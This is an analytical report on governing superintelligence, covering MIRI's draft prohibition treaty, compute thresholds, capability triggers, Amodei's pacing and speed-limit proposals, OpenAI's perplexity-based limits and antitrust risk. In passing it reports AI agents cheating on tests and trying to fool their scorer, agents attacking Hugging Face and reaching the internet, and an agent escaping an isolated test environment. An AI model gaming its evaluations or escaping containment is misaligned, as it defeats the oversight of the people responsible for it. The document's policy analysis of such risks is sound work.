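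Nobody can say how a superintelligence would work inside, so a technical standard for one would be guesswork. Governments know much more about who would build it, what kind of hardware those companies use, and which facts the public would want to know after an accident. Rules about reporting, inspection and access to laboratories depend mainly on this knowledge.

### Who gains from early rules, and who loses

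Two political arguments for waiting would hold even if lawmakers knew exactly what to regulate. One is that early rules may entrench today's leading firms. Frazier warns that high compliance costs and vague safety standards can favour incumbents and so concentrate power, one of the dangers the rules are supposed to reduce. For example, if complying costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%.

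Other critics suspect this is the purpose. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, worries about a handful of companies using the fear of AI to exclude everyone else.

Lawmakers have tried to avoid entrenching the leading firms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on the most advanced models, apply their main duties only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though Frazier reports that start-ups dispute whether this spares them. A rule about superintelligence should be easier to confine to the leading firms, since few others would be capable of breaking it. A warning can also be true even if the company giving it benefits. The risk of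 entrenchment is a good reason to distrust rules that the leading firms draft, but a weaker reason to have no rules, because those firms are already powerful without them.

The problem is harder between countries. A treaty that stopped AI development at its present level would preserve the lead of the US and China over everyone else, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left a few states with nuclear weapons.

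The other argument is that attention to superintelligence draws attention away from present harms. Amber Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the public debate in September 2026, as they have about once a year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in large AI experiments. Sinha thinks that talk of escaping machine minds misdirects public concern. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power become far more important than the catastrophic risks. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that their case against preparing for superintelligence does not extend to laws about harms like these.

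This displacement may be small. American state legislators introduced 700 bills on AI in 2024, the year after the open letter, and some states have since considered how often a companion chatbot should remind people that it is a machine. National governments can evidently work on several AI problems at once. The argument may be stronger for diplomacy, because summits can cover only a few subjects and small countries have few experts to send. But the attack on Hugging Face, a present harm, helped set off the September debate.

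### What extra time would be for

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the pause proposed in the 2023 letter "made little sense back then". He doubted that anyone could have made good use of the extra time, because the models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Studying them to make future AI safe, he argued, would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Present models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so he now thinks that spending an extra year or two on that research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is one reason he now wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities. He is also worried by how much faster AI has advanced since the summer, mainly, he thinks, because AI helps build its successors.

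Amodei's judgement about 2023 is plausible for laboratory research, but governments could have used a pause to train inspectors, draft treaties or work out how to check what a data centre was doing. None of that requires a model that can deceive anyone. He adds that slowing down now would give the public more time to deliberate, which was also true in 2023. His company would have lost from a pause then and, as one of the leaders, has less to lose from a coordinated slowdown now. That is a reason to judge the argument without relying on his authority, though it does not make him wrong.

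Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, defines capability restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) as the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. A government can build this ability without using it. If the best moment to slow down comes when models are dangerous enough to be informative but not yet out of control, that moment may be short, and only governments that had prepared could use it.

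### Rules that a measured capability would trigger

Such preparation could consist of rules that take effect only when tests show that AI systems have a specified capability. This partly addresses Collingridge's dilemma, since lawmakers would agree on the response early and apply it once there was evidence. Amodei proposes a similar approach in stages, starting with outside testers who would examine every model trained above a compute threshold for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three). The government could block a model that failed. Stricter rules could follow if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft. Frazier would add sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, so that rules can also be relaxed.

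Even people who want to wait for evidence have to prepare the response beforehand. A trigger has to be set well below the dangerous level, and how far below depends on how long the response takes. Imagine that some dangerous ability doubles every four months. If governments need two years to pass a law after the trigger is reached, the ability will double six times in the meantime, so the trigger has to be set at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level. Few people would accept strict rules on such faint evidence. If the law already exists and takes two months to switch on, the trigger can be set at about 71% of the dangerous level. But if progress then speeds up and the ability doubles every two months, it will be about 41% past the dangerous level when the law takes effect.

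They also need measurements they can trust. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that GPT-4's reported score in the top 10% on the American bar exam was very weak evidence of whether it could practise law, so a trigger based on exams could go off too early. It could also fail to go off if systems cheat on their tests, as the agents at OpenAI tried to do. Narayanan and Kapoor have been planning an early-warning system that would show when AI agents cross thresholds for large real-world effects, which is the kind of measurement a trigger would need.

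### If AGI is only a few years away

If AGI arrived in 2029, the case for resilience would hold up best. Hospitals and power grids would need better defences against any attacker, human or AI, and there would be less time to build them. The entrenchment argument would become more pressing, because the first companies with AGI could become far more powerful than any company today. But it would then support strict rules for those companies at least as much as caution about rules.

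Slow adoption would still protect some jobs for a while, but it would do little about attackers and nothing about systems that developers use inside their own laboratories to build better ones. Narayanan expects that if his framework fails, it will fail in this last case. The displacement argument would be much weaker because superintelligence would no longer be a distant subject, although the present harms would continue.

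The worry about targeting the wrong features would still count against detailed technical rules, but treaties take so long that it would be a poor reason to put off everything else. Some who favour waiting already accept this. Narayanan and Kapoor say that early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more international cooperation would help whatever AI turns out to be. The research organisation RAND, which assumes that superintelligence may be coming, recommends similar measures to the US government. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, RAND wants the country to keep its options open, develop technology for verifying possible agreements and prepare emergency plans.

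The two sides still disagree about openly published models. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage them to promote competition and defence, while staying ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. That risk is modest if AGI is decades away, and the benefits they describe could easily outweigh it, but with AGI three years away, a government might have only a few releases in which to discover that its policy was wrong.

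## A treaty to prohibit superintelligence

Some advocates of early rules want to prohibit anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. The most detailed attempt to write this as a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's best-known figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction.

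The four drafters think readers can support a halt without being so sure. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one, since nuclear regulators already guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They call their numbers best guesses and say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. An earlier version on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, came with the admission that its writers were neither policymakers nor "well-versed in international law".

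### Two governments in charge

Each party to the treaty would promise not to develop superintelligence, to stop anyone on its territory from doing so, and to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop others elsewhere. Nobody knows which step would produce a superintelligence, so the promise would also cover activities that "materially advance" toward one.

Any state could join, but the US and China would run the agreement. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others and would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would track chips, review training plans and propose changes to the limits. Its director-general could change a limit alone in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council could also amend the agreement, and amendments would take effect as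 soon as its members agreed. Other parties could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years.

The drafters defend this arrangement on practical grounds. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the US and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two countries therefore have to agree first and then bring in everyone else. But a country such as India or Brazil would be accepting rules that the US and China could rewrite without its consent.

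Taiwan poses a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. The drafters propose copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its facilities under an agreement that also includes the US.

### What the compute thresholds would stop

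The treaty would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The drafters would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The times in the table assume Nvidia H100 chips, the drafters' unit of computing power, running at half their top speed.

| Threshold | Training compute | Rule above it | Time to reach it with 16 H100s | With 1,000 H100s |
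|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | Training needs advance approval and monitoring | 7 days | 3 hours |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | No further training run of this size on a model that already exists | 73 days | 28 hours |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | No training run of this size at all | 2 years | 12 days |

A hobbyist would be unlikely to cross even the lowest threshold by accident, but the highest is still far below what leading companies use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the highest threshold allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that threshold. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement adds that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the threshold, and that the first was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

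The drafters set the limit this low to leave a margin for better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute. They point out that arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged the US and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

Existing models would remain legal. OpenAI could keep selling access to its current chatbots, and people could keep using models they had downloaded. Only further training on a large scale would be illegal. The Technical Body could exempt activities it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and could let some of them exceed the Strict Threshold.

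The agreement tolerates existing models because, in August 2025, its drafters thought that AI systems did not obviously seem capable of research that would bring superintelligence much closer. That is harder to believe now that Amodei attributes much of the recent acceleration to AI that helps build its successors. If governments signed the agreement today and left the newest models running, they would also have to control what people used those models for, which the drafters expect to be much harder than detecting the training of a new model.

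### A training run just above the limit

Suppose France has joined, and a French company wants to train a general-purpose language model with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% above the Strict Threshold. On 1,000 H100s this would take about 13 days. If the company rented the chips for $2 an hour each, it would pay roughly $620,000, which is very little by industry standards.

France would have to forbid the run. If the company went ahead anyway, the parties would presume that it was trying to build a superintelligence, regardless of what it intended to use the model for. The company could ask for an exemption, but the drafters intend exemptions mainly for safety tests and narrow applications.

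The company would probably cut the run to 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which would be legal only with permission. Before training began, France would have to report the plan to the Technical Body, including all the code and data and an estimate of the compute. The company could use only training methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the data centre and give written approval, and either could refuse or demand changes. During training, the Technical Body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. Inspectors could not take data away, but the company would still have to show its trade secrets to people working for two governments whose own companies compete with it.

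After the main run, the company could, again with approval, use up to 10²³ FLOP to train the model further so that it answered questions well. The two stages could then total 1.09 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly the size of the forbidden run. The draft does not make clear whether successive runs on one model count together, so negotiators would have to settle that.

### Chips and research

Limits on training would achieve little if companies could train in secret. Within 120 days, each state would have to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Officials would also track new chips from the factory onward, and the Council could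 cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling. Inspectors' ability to check any of this depends on methods that are still immature.

The drafters also want to restrict research. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so a limit on compute alone would gradually stop working. States would therefore have to control or ban research that made general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, allowed training to be spread over many small sites, or produced better AI chips. Nobody could publish, teach or fund the banned research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

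Each state would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and to punish violations. The drafters think this is manageable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, whom American and Chinese officials could interview. Their main legal precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. American courts have never settled whether that is compatible with free speech. A 1979 case against a publication that wanted to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb might have decided the question, but the government dropped it.

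The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks, because governments ran most early nuclear weapons research themselves, whereas universities all over the world teach machine learning and anyone with a laptop can try out an idea. The drafters concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and a democratic legislature would probably find this part of the agreement the hardest to accept.

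### Violations, outsiders and withdrawal

A state that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. The Council could order a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the host state would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could require closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, or call for sanctions.

But the Council acts only by consensus, so the US and China could each block inspections on their own territory. To enforce the treaty against each other, they would have to rely on their own intelligence services, whistleblowers (to whom the parties would offer asylum), and what the draft calls "Protective Actions".

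Any party could take measures such as sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres if it had "credible evidence" that someone was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Except in an emergency, the party would first have to use milder means, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

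States outside the agreement would be just as exposed to attack. Members would also normally not sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and the drafters count access to chips as a reason to join. The right to withdraw would have little practical value. A state would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still be subject to Protective Actions.

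### The compute cap of 2023

The MIRI draft had a much shorter predecessor, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023). Andrea Miotti, who then worked at the AI company Conjecture, proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, with safety regulation starting at 10²¹. The treaty would have banned AGI by name, as well as the development, possession and use of any system above the ceiling, including GPT-4, which was already on the market.

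In other ways the 2023 text was milder. It did not limit research or provide for military action, and states would have reported suspected violations to the Security Council. The parties would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, and would have negotiated the creation of an enforcement agency later. That agency could have lifted the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Two years later, the MIRI team accepted the large models already in use, but relied much more on controlling chips, research and states outside the treaty.

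### Who supports a prohibition

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The statement appeared on 22 October 2025 with an unusual mix of supporters. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), adds Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and five Nobel laureates. The statement had 32,214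 signatures at an early count and 71,390 at a later, undated one.

People can sign the statement without wanting anything like the MIRI agreement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, takes it to mean roughly that, under present conditions, nobody should be allowed to do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He values the statement for showing how many people hold that view, and doesn't think it needs to include a particular policy. Someone who agrees with him could easily oppose a limit that would rule out another model like GPT-4.

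In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an article for the magazine Persuasion, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants the US to ban superintelligence at home first and then build an international agreement. He proposes that members use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tries to develop it, but does not mention air strikes.

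Miotti argues that such a treaty could work, citing as evidence that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. This is a poor comparison for a ban on building superintelligence. India, Pakistan and North Korea all built nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and the world has survived. The MIRI drafters believe that a single superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so a ban would have to prevent anyone from ever building one.

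Miotti (2026) returned to the subject in TIME in September, urging governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". By then some legislators agreed, and Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the US and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 members of the British Parliament asked their government to support the British bill, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

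### Why the ban would have to come before AGI

The MIRI agreement targets superintelligence, but its drafters want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that can do AI research, because such a system might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years. In Chapter 8 of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) goes further and proposes a way to prevent AGI itself.

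The drafters also give what is probably the best argument for an early ban, and it does not depend on a fast takeoff. As long as no dangerous model exists, governments only have to stop people from training one, which takes many chips in one place. Once one exists, they also have to control everyone who runs it. Running a model takes much less hardware, so governments would have to watch what people did with AI in far more places, and a stolen copy could be enough to defeat the effort.

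Delay would make enforcement harder in other ways. Chips are spreading to more countries, and governments that come to see superintelligence as a military advantage may start hiding their data centres. Miotti fears that within a few years the amount of computing power needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor.

An early ban also has the disadvantage that governments would have to impose its burdens based on a forecast, before they had seen the danger. If the forecast were wrong, they might never find out.

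### The costs of delay

The most obvious drawback of a prohibition is losing whatever good a superintelligence would have done, especially in medicine. The drafters reply that people could keep using existing AI and develop narrow systems for tasks such as drug discovery. That would preserve some of the benefit, but nobody knows how much.

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would soon prevent nearly all of these deaths, which is about the most generous assumption possible. Then someone who cares only about people now alive should accept a year's delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. On these rough figures, if the risk is 10% and a halt would remove it entirely, a halt of up to about 13 years saves more lives than it loses. The limit rises to about 27 years if superintelligence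 would prevent only half of the deaths, or to about 67 years if it would prevent nearly all of them but the risk is 50%.

The drafters say that a 10% risk is reason enough for a halt, and that the halt might have to last decades. On these assumptions, someone who counts only people alive today cannot consistently accept both claims. Both claims make sense for someone who also cares about future generations, because extinction would prevent all of those lives as well. They are also consistent if the risk is much higher than 10%, as the drafters believe. If a superintelligence built today would probably kill everyone, it probably would not cure anyone, and people would lose very little by waiting.

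### A ban without an end date

The agreement would last indefinitely, and none of its fifteen articles contains a test for ending the ban. The drafters suggest some conditions for ending it in the accompanying report. Researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, should have a record of success over several years, and experts should agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. There should also be strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Political leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

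The drafters answer that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk or might not be enough, and that leaders could always end a long halt early. That is a fair reason not to fix a date, but it leaves open who decides when to lift the ban. Under the Council's consensus rule, either the US or China could keep it in place forever, even if every other country wanted to lift it.

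A halt might also slow the alignment research that is supposed to allow it to end. Amodei has said that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. If today's models are also too weak, researchers could spend decades studying the wrong systems. They could still work with the largest existing models, and the Technical Body could allow bigger training runs for safety tests. The drafters reject the main alternative, letting more advanced AI do the alignment research, because they expect early AGI to be either unable to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to be given it.

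### Force against states that never agreed

Members of the agreement would claim a right to bomb a data centre in a country that had refused to join. The drafters base this claim on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that some governments might be reckless enough to build superintelligence even if most understood the danger, so a ban without enforcement would not protect anyone. The MIRI team adds that states already use sabotage and force against other countries' nuclear programs. The US and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer program to destroy Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The team thinks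 it is better to write down when force is acceptable than to leave that to each government's judgement.

Written limits would help only if someone enforced them. The Council would review each Protective Action afterwards, but the US or China could veto any finding against its own attack. A government could use thin evidence about a rival's data centre as a pretext for attacking it, and the agreement would give the victim no independent body to appeal to. The drafters' precedents also show that force and sanctions often fail. They acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons despite years of sanctions.

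Some critics worry more about what governments would do at home with the power to monitor data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence.

### Defining what is banned

Legislators have already had trouble defining superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the US senator's bill would outlaw features that its sponsors say today's systems have. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That definition excludes today's chatbots, but nobody could safely test whether a system met it.

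In practice the treaty would rely mainly on its compute thresholds. The drafters compare them to the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests that the US and the Soviet Union agreed to in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument than a description. The comparison is imperfect, though, because training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, whereas a bomb's yield directly measures its destructive power. The thresholds would forbid many harmless models, and they could miss a dangerous one trained with less compute using a new method.

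The restrictions on research are meant to prevent that second mistake. But they raise the problem of definition again, because someone has to decide which ideas lead toward superintelligence and which merely make a medical program work better. The draft leaves this to a division of the Technical Body, which could revise the definition as the field changed. A researcher with a new idea would have to ask that division whether pursuing it was legal.

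## Agreed limits on the pace of development

The heads of the leading American AI companies have not joined the call for a prohibition, but several say they want to slow down. They propose forms of pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Unlike the MIRI agreement, which would stop companies at a fixed amount of training compute, pacing would let them keep training better models, but no faster than they could show that people still had control of them.

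### Amodei's three steps

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a plan whose steps need not come strictly in order. In the first step, each leading company would host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei thinks this would make a promise to slow down verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, after the attack on Hugging Face was over. Evaluators who already worked there might have heard in May that agents were reaching the internet.

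Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors and has since begun working with evaluators. Apollo Research, an evaluation group whose work includes *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), has announced a pilot with OpenAI. The White House accord of September encourages similar arrangements.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. In the third step, the US and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and verifiable. He later named China as one of these governments and said the US should keep its export controls on chips while it negotiates. Those two aims partly conflict, because Chinese officials could reasonably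 suspect that the US wants to keep them behind if it denies them chips while asking them to slow down.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls for a law on the most advanced models, based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, admit embedded evaluators, observe "speed limits" that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole.

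The speed limit would require a company that trains a model more capable than any before it to wait before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law set the wait at 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), who cites Reuters in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen it.

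The effect of a wait depends on how often new models appear. If a company finishes one every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research about 16% of the time. Researchers could use the previous model meanwhile, so the company would barely slow down. But if AI shortened the cycle to 20 days, the same wait would exclude the newest model 70% of the time. A wait also limits how many times a year one model can help build the next, to about 26 with a 14-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait. A wait therefore does little to slow present progress but would do more if development sped up, which is sensible for a rule against runaway self-improvement.

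The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a wait of 14 days is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days. Six of the waits Amodei wants in law would total 12 to 18 months, which is close to the extra year or two that he says researchers need. Even that total is an upper limit, because work would continue during each wait.

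The promise is also hard for outsiders to check. Someone has to decide whether a model advances the frontier, and whether an engineer who asks it to speed up training software is doing capabilities research. Embedded evaluators could investigate such cases, which is a good reason to have them in place before any limit on the pace of development.

Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

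### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to themselves. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before exceeding each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. For the first limit, it would have to show that people could still monitor what the models were doing.

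Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading laboratory should promise the same. They want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment, and says this kind of caution does hurt its competitive position. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal has no figure for the first limit, no one assigned to check compliance and no penalty.

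### Perplexity

A limit needs a measure, and the one that OpenAI suggests is perplexity. Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, so that it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). At every point the model assigns a probability to each token that could follow. Perplexity shows how well it did on text it had not seen before. If the tokens that actually came next had received the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *pₙ*, then

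log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Lower scores are better. A model that was always certain of the right token would have a perplexity of 1, and one that always spread its probability evenly over ten tokens, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 10.

If a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, the product of those probabilities is 0.04, and its natural logarithm is −3.22. Dividing 3.22 by four gives a log-perplexity of 0.80, so the perplexity is about 2.2. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

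*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores OpenAI has published for its own models. The last two columns of the table show these scores converted, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | above 45% |
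| Range in which OpenAI's chief scientist expects new transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

The differences look small, but they add up over a long text. GPT-4 would assign a typical 100-token passage a probability about 3,000 times higher than GPT-3.5 would.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure a week before Altman and Brockman adopted it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from training a better predictor, and that other techniques mostly make use of it. Companies could therefore track progress with one number, the predictor's perplexity, no matter how much of the development they had automated. Perplexity has stayed informative since GPT-3.5, whereas exam-like benchmarks stop being informative within months. Unlike the compute thresholds in the MIRI agreement,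 it would also detect a model that reached the same level with less computation.

Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he expects current auditing methods to work less well there and models to notice more often that they are being tested. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers stop at a common limit until they reach a concrete monitoring milestone, such as a successor to current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes as it works.

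### Objections to a perplexity limit

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures. He considers perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic argues that under such a limit companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the time to find better ways to train models.

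A limit on perplexity would not capture gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success, because perplexity describes the model before that stage. Lorica cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points to a stronger example in OpenAI's own figures, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity although almost three years of progress separate them. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, they could still have built most of what OpenAI built up to late 2025.

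Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that openly published reasoning models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open models did (the range is 35% to 75%). As a rough estimate, such a limit might therefore make a year's progress take about two years. Ivanov thinks this may not hold for the leading companies, which would put far more effort into the later stages of training if a cap left them no other way to improve.

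A limit that moved effort from prediction to reinforcement learning might slow the growth of capabilities but could also make models less safe. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well, which might encourage behaviour like that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were mostly trying to find out how to fool their scorer.

Other critics worry that different companies' scores are hard to compare and easy to game. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If a company divided the four-token text above into five tokens and its model still gave the whole text a probability of 0.04, log-perplexity would fall from 0.80 to 0.64. The model would appear to have passed the whole range that worries Pachocki without having improved. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to correct, and it is. Companies could, for example,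 divide by the number of characters instead. Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, so they would need to read a company's training code and data.

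A cap also lets unused progress build up, because researchers would keep finding better training methods. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief, could then use them all at once. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the rate MIRI's drafters cite, a ninefold improvement would build up over a two-year cap. Larsen and his co-authors still think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They would add limits on research into better methods, which would bring pacing closer to the most contentious part of MIRI's treaty.

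### Antitrust law

American law makes it risky for competitors to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back their products is close to what it was written to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can both gain by keeping to the safe speed, but a court might treat their agreement as a cartel. Good intentions are a poor defence, as an engineers' association found in 1978 when the Supreme Court rejected its argument that price competition would endanger public safety.

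On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's first essay became news, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The plaintiffs must prove there was an agreement, and several executives publicly praising the same idea is weak evidence of one. But a lawsuit can discourage talks even if it fails.

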